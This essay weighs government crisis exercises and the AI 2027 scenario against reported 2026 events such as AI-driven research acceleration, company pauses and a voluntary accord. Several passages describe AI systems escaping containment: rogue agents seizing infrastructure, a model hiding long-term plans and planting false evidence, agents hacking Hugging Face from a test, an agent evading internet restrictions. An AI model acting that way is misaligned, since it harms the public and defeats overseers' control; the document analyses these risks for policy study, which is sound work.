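Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to build up its own understanding of advanced American and foreign AI, and to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first gives a lasting advantage. Without such an assessment, their advice depended on what they already believed. Their estimates of how long they had to act depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a major advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing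 the government's usual procedures.

A government could do some of the checking in advance. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test for a tenfold speed-up requires ten weeks of work without recent AI and one week with the new system. If officials finished the ten-week part before the company asked for help, they could have an answer little more than a week after the request, instead of waiting at least ten weeks. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends giving the government more AI experts and better access to AI, and a test like this would need both.

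When officials cannot check a claim, the effect depends on whether they are deciding to help the company or to restrain it. The company can continue its research with its own money while they decide. A two-month delay in deciding whether to support the company leaves it without some assistance, but the same delay in deciding whether to stop it allows two more months of unrestricted development.

### What participants recommended in Two Moonshots

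After debating what was holding the companies back, participants often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations. They also identified ways to give companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Much of this advice suits a race that lasts for years. A government can hand over data within weeks, but a new power station would probably not be running before China's twelve-month deadline.

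Members of the group drew opposite conclusions from the same briefing. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Max Harms observed of AI 2027 that people's worry about misalignment depends heavily on what they already believed, and this seems to apply here too.

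Supporting an entente with China was the closest participants came to arguing for a slowdown. RAND's summary of the six runs doesn't mention anyone proposing that the American company stop, or give the number of people who supported each side. An entente could include a joint slowdown, but it could also be limited to sharing safety research or promising not to attack each other's datacentres. Nobody played China, so the exercises didn't test what China would want in return.

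In its request, the American company also frames the decision as whether to help it. Officials can refuse or attach conditions to the money, but the company hasn't asked them whether it should continue. Worried researchers writing a memo would ask them that question directly.

### European officials and a company they had paid for

Later exercises show what can happen after a government agrees to such a request. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty officials played cabinet members in a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

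Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure and harming a company the government regarded as a strategic asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's account, which might be biased, and on whatever else it chose to share.

One priority that came out of the sessions was to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This would help only if the government secured the right to that information before it paid, because afterwards it would have its own reasons to avoid bad news. The American officials in Two Moonshots, for example, could have demanded outside testing of the company's system in return for their support.

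The European officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on thresholds in advance. This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to choose a trigger point before an intelligence explosion begins. A workshop with members of Congress (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) suggests why choosing one would be hard. Participants broadly agreed that the risks emerge as AI systems become more capable and don't depend on a single technological milestone. Any trigger would mark one point in a gradual process, and some officials would think it too early.

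### Robot Insurgency: an attack by an unknown enemy

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack takes over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and similar attacks occur around the world. The committee meets before anyone knows who is responsible.

In all four runs, participants debated who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would prevent China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought America and China would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before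 the AI spread.

Participants didn't think the government could pursue all of these at once. It would be very hard to mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely on network security. They found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacentres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

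In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and taken over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Participants in every run wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

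According to Smith and colleagues, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. Private companies make and operate most of the machines that officials would want to switch off, and some of those companies are abroad. Participants in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems needed to organise a response. These exercises suggest that an emergency shutdown system like the one officials plan in AI 2027 would be valuable only if someone could still trigger it after the AI had escaped.

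### How a rogue AI could provoke a confrontation with China

The attack in Robot Insurgency is far stronger evidence of misalignment than OpenBrain's September memo, which describes only suspicious test results. But officials can't recognise it as evidence about AI until they know an AI was responsible, and before then it looks like the work of a foreign enemy.

China is an obvious suspect. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls it the most prolific state hacker in the world. Suppose officials initially think that China is nine times as likely as a rogue AI to be responsible, leaving other suspects aside. They then learn of similar attacks in many countries, which they consider five times as likely if the attacker is a rogue AI than if it is China. The odds that China is responsible fall from 9:1 to 9:5, which is still a 64 percent chance. So officials could interpret the evidence correctly and still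 blame the wrong party.

Whether 64 percent is enough to act on depends on which mistake would be worse. Confronting China makes sense if

q × B > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that China is responsible, B is what America would lose by failing to confront a guilty China, and C is what it would lose by confronting an innocent one. If the two losses are equal, officials should confront China once q passes 50 percent. If C is three times as large as B, the threshold rises to 75 percent. In this scenario C is very large, because if China is innocent, America needs its help to stop the AI.

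Physical evidence could mislead officials too. RAND's participants noted that many of the robots might be imported. If Chinese-made robots had killed people in Los Angeles, officials could easily blame Chinese sabotage. A capable AI might also plant false evidence. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, so an attack by its copies could really come from computers in China.

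If officials blame China, they will probably conclude that China has a powerful AI weapon and that America needs a better one. They might then tell their own company to go faster, although the attack was a reason to stop and check whether the company's systems were safe. Sending more forces towards Taiwan would also make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate once investigators identified the attacker.

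Officials can't avoid this danger by assuming that every such attack comes from a rogue AI. If China learned that Washington would respond to a rogue AI by asking for help, it could make its own attacks look like the work of one.

Some evidence also suggests that uncertainty makes people cautious. An account of other cyber crisis games, republished by the website The Republic of Agora (2025), reports that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure a government was behind an attack. But RAND's participants said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive responses. A real committee would probably feel both reactions, and the aggressive one might well be stronger if its members expected another attack within hours.

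In every run, participants thought it would help to set up a back channel to China about rogue AI before such a crisis. They wanted it for the second turn, when both countries know what they are facing, but it could be more useful in the first. Chinese officials could report attacks on their networks and offer evidence that American investigators could check. A guilty government might invent such attacks, so the channel would work best if technical staff on both sides already knew each other and had agreed on what evidence to exchange.

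### When an attack becomes a reason to build more AI

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some participants argued that America would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, even though an attack by rogue AI might seem a reason to stop developing AI, at least for a time. They wanted plans for rapidly developing and deploying defensive AI in response to a cyberattack.

This doesn't have to mean continuing at full speed, because a system that finds and fixes software vulnerabilities could be narrower and easier to check than the most capable model available. But developers would use the same computing power and many of the same researchers for both. A government that ordered a pause would have to decide what counted as defensive work, and a company that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to describe its research as defensive.

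After playing through a dire cyber scenario in 2027 with technology executives, the US Army was also considering more autonomy for its AI agents, especially in wartime, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, suggested that people might accept more risk during a wave of cyberattacks than in peacetime. Accepting more risk could be sensible when the attacker is human, but if the attacker is a misaligned AI, the defending agents might share its faults, particularly if they are copies of the same model.

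Members of Congress have practised similar crises, with China as the opponent. In an exercise held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 21 July 2026, members of two House committees played the US government. An AI agent played the Chinese government, and was trained on Chinese doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Defense One (2026) covered a game that lawmakers played that month about a crisis over Taiwan, which may have been the same exercise. Players had to decide which networks to defend first and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. The attacks they faced included an AI misinformation campaign and an attempt to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions.

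These are realistic problems, but in each of them a human enemy uses AI as a weapon or exploits it as a weakness. Officials who have practised only for such attacks may be quicker to suspect China when they face a rogue AI. An organiser could reduce this risk by occasionally running the same opening with a different culprit, as Robot Insurgency allows.

RAND's series has also covered misuse by people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. RAND ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants and published the results in April 2026. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority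 was better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance would help with dangerous viruses from any source, but it would not slow AI development.

### What these crises leave out

Neither Two Moonshots nor Robot Insurgency centres on AI that is automating AI research. A company might claim to have AGI without its research having sped up much. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread and take over factories, but they don't design better successors. This makes the second meeting much easier than it would be during an intelligence explosion. At a progress multiplier of 50, the week between the meetings would bring almost a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, so the briefing from the first meeting would be badly out of date by the second.

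The exercises also skip the period when stopping would be easiest. In AI 2027, the committee has to decide about a system that still runs in the company's datacentres, based on evidence that reasonable people dispute. By the time RAND's participants meet, people have died and the agents are outside anyone's control. The participants can discuss shutting down robots and power systems, but this is a different decision from whether a company should train its next model.

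No one plays the companies in the simulated Principals Committee, although they hold much of the information that officials need. A company can make a request, but it can't bargain, threaten to sue or withhold test results. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) point out that private firms dominate advanced AI research and that governments alone are unlikely to manage its risks in time. Their study uses interviews and five RAND exercises to examine what businesses and civil society could do.

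The participants' decisions also don't affect what happens in the exercise, because RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance. If a group recommended military action against China in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, it would still learn a week later that AI agents were responsible, but it wouldn't have to deal with a Chinese response. The exercise can therefore show that the responses conflict, but not how much damage the wrong one would do. This makes the exercises similar to the opinion-gathering events that Rubel doesn't count as games.

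### What the number of runs and the supplied options allow

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, but four groups provide limited evidence. Even if they had been independent groups drawn at random from American officials, the true share of such groups that would say this could be as low as about 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ten unanimous runs would raise that lower bound to 74 percent. But these groups weren't random, and most of their members weren't officials. The scenario had also told them that the AI was spreading all over the world, which made cooperation an obvious answer.

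RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the later exercises, but it means that groups could have differed because they were given slightly different scenarios and options. A committee given options for retaliating and for shutting down networks will spend most of its two hours on those. If nobody proposes pausing AI development, it may be because nobody wants a pause or because the staff didn't list it as an option. Officials in a real crisis would also depend on their staff for options, so whoever writes the list could have considerable influence over the decision.

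The exercise in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* lasted a full day, so participants had more time. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held it in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The extra time should make it easier for participants to propose something the organisers hadn't thought of, although a real committee might not have a full day.

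RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations. That is enough that RAND could vary one feature at a time and compare the results. RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with better courses of action, and may let participants identify the attacker quickly. If groups with that ability no longer prepared to confront China, that would support the participants' belief that they need better attribution. RAND could also add a course of action that pauses the training of new models and see how many groups choose it.

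## How the fictional triggers compare with events of 2026

Several events that push officials towards a decision in the scenarios had real counterparts in 2026, but in a different order. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, months before outsiders had a good estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training without a government order. President Trump refused to slow the industry down, but he signed a voluntary accord with six companies and agreed to talk to China about AI.

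### How much AI was speeding up AI research

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Later that month, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings made by its own models.

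The 26 percent figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. If Claude had finished that share of the work instantly and given no help with the rest, research would have gone only about 35 percent faster. But Claude took time to do its share and also helped with the rest, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They are confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts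 for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

METR's estimate covers all progress in capabilities, whereas AI 2027's progress multiplier covers only algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary progress in the scenario. If AI is responsible for 80 percent of a doubling of the pace, it has raised the overall pace to 1.8 times the old one, which requires a progress multiplier of 2.6. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives multipliers from about 1.5 to 4.2. These figures may be slightly too low, because researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period.

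In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi estimates that Anthropic is several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. The conversion above puts Anthropic roughly level with the scenario or slightly ahead, though the uncertainty is large enough that it could be well behind.

### Doubts about whether the acceleration will last

METR's benchmark estimate rests on one year of faster progress at one company. Its main figure is 1.9 times the old rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

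Public models show less of a change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in September that the best score on its capabilities index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders can't examine them.

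Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks show. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the results of METR's interviews and some informal staff polls. Employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. If progress has only doubled, either they overestimate the benefit or something other than their productivity, such as waiting for experiments, is limiting the research.

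METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also heard that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, not working alone. Kirgis and colleagues showed why this difference matters in an experiment published in July, which gave AI agents the research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

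### What the public and the government could find out

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty, giving a central estimate just below 2x and adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the private indicators.

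The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is another difficulty for the trigger point that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, because people can disagree about whether a company has reached it even after seeing the company's data.

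Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but it doesn't apply to showing it to officials in confidence, and Zvi wants Congress to subpoena it.

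The President in AI 2027 has to take OpenBrain's word that its systems are safe. Officials in 2026 could at least read an outside assessment by METR, which was not paid for the work. But Anthropic had invited METR to do it, and the findings cover only that company.

### AI agents that broke into other companies

In July, OpenAI said that its AI systems had left a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). METR's later investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

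The Hugging Face attack is far stronger evidence than OpenBrain's September memo that developers can't fully control their systems, but weaker evidence of the kind of misalignment the memo is about. METR thought the agents in the attack were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored, whereas Agent-4 hides long-term plans of its own. A company can plausibly promise better containment after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but it may have to give up a model that is plotting against it.

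The breach was also easier to attribute than the attack in RAND's Robot Insurgency, where officials hold their first meeting without knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI could find this out because the agents were running in its own tests. If copies of a model had been running on someone else's computers, the developer might have had no records to check.

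In AI 2027, the public learns about the danger when a whistleblower leaks a memo. In 2026, much of the warning came from people willing to be named. Employees wrote a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. In AI 2027, by contrast, OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to keep going.

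### Chinese copying without a confirmed theft

By early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a leading American model's weights. The closest counterpart to the theft of Agent-2 is distillation, which means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* lists six of the companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The Chinese embassy called the accusation an attack on China's progress, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

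A rival gains much less from distillation than from theft. Distillation works only on models the rival can query, so it shouldn't work on the unreleased systems Anthropic uses for its own research. Someone who stole the weights of one of those systems could start using it for AI research almost immediately, as DeepCent does with Agent-2.

The American response was correspondingly mild. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign datacentres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In AI 2027, by contrast, the President responds to the theft with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

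The agencies claimed that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. If so, Kokotajlo has a better case for regulating American companies first. Bessent drew the opposite conclusion, and Frudd (2026) quotes him in *Bessent* calling continued progress at American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His conclusion fits how officials reason in AI 2027 after they learn of the theft.

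A theft may already have happened unnoticed. In NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Coxon says he is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies are inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the article gives no proof. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some staff had thought for years that foreign governments could get at the company's technology fairly easily. One person told the newspaper that in August OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. In AI 2027, the White House puts its own people into OpenBrain's security team only after the theft.

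### The companies pause and the President declines to

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It reportedly also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

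In AI 2027, OpenBrain never pauses without a vote of the Oversight Committee, and in Veld's scenario no company dares to slow down alone. The real pauses suggest that companies will do more after an embarrassing accident than they do in either story. Still, the August pauses were short and covered only part of the work, so no company lost much of its lead. They don't show that a company would give up months of progress while a rival was two months behind.

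Trump said in late September that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, but *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump also signed an executive order that day, which mainly tells agencies to call the technology "super intelligence" and imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026).

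Since early October, the government has built some machinery around the accord. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It was at work by the middle of the month with a 120-day clock, and it told the laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December, officials met the companies and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

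- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for checking that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and an independent committee of each board is to aim to meet and review compliance.

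That list includes unexpected access, which is what happened at Hugging Face, so the accord addresses the year's clearest failure. But it gives officials less power than they have on AI 2027's Oversight Committee, where they vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and none of the published dates lets an official order a company to stop training. An auditor could still make a difference if it had to tell the government about findings like the September memo, but CNA doesn't mention such a duty.

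### Talks with China before a crisis

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Participants in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel like this before a crisis, and diplomats in AI 2027 never get one. But the channel was still unfinished in November, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides were due to settle its details within days.

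The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected global AI regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. They did agree that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI systems make. According to Frudd, Trump also told a reporter that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

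Bessent said explicitly that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and he is right that it wouldn't slow either side down. A company could follow the rule about military decisions and still let an AI design its own successor, which is how people lose control in AI 2027's race ending. A verified slowdown like Plan A would require the two governments to inspect each other's datacentres, and neither leader appears to have offered that. The real talks are best compared with the sketches that AI 2027's diplomats make in August, though the real talks have gone further and began when the two countries had less to fear from each other's AI.

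### How the timetable compares with AI 2027's

| Event | AI 2027 | Real events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes algorithmic progress about three times as fast | January 2027 | Perhaps nearly reached at Anthropic by October |
| A rival steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | No public confirmation |
| The public learns of a serious control problem | October 2027, from a leak | July 2026, from OpenAI |
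| A leading developer pauses some training on its own initiative | Never | August and September 2026 |
| Officials get a vote on whether to keep using a model | October 2027 | Not under the accord |
| Washington and Beijing agree on something about AI | 2028, in the slowdown ending | September and November 2026 |

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It judged that quantitative progress was very roughly 65 percent as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Although this was a self-assessment, the finding of slower progress counts against the scenario's dates. The grading covers capabilities and the AI industry in 2025, so it can't test the scenario's account of the White House in 2027.

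In AI 2027, the fictional White House puts winning first until the committee votes in October 2027, so a government that refuses to slow down in 2026 is consistent with both endings. Trump's statements therefore don't show which way a vote like the committee's would go. They are somewhat harder to reconcile with Plan A, where officials change their minds after several scares, but in that scenario a president elected in 2028 makes the decision.

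The systems of 2026 are also much weaker than Agent-4. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. A president who won't slow the development of such systems might act differently if researchers told him that a model more capable than any of them was deceiving them. Or he might have grown used to incidents that companies contained, which would make the next warning easier to dismiss. One year under one president gives little basis for choosing between these possibilities.

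Who makes the decision depends on how fast AI progresses. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its White House recognises the intelligence explosion 28 months later. AI 2027's own assessment put progress in 2025 at 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace continues, recognition would take about 43 months and come in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. If progress instead continues at the pace METR found for 2026, which would put Anthropic level with the scenario, officials will reach the same point in the second half of 2027, while Trump is still President.
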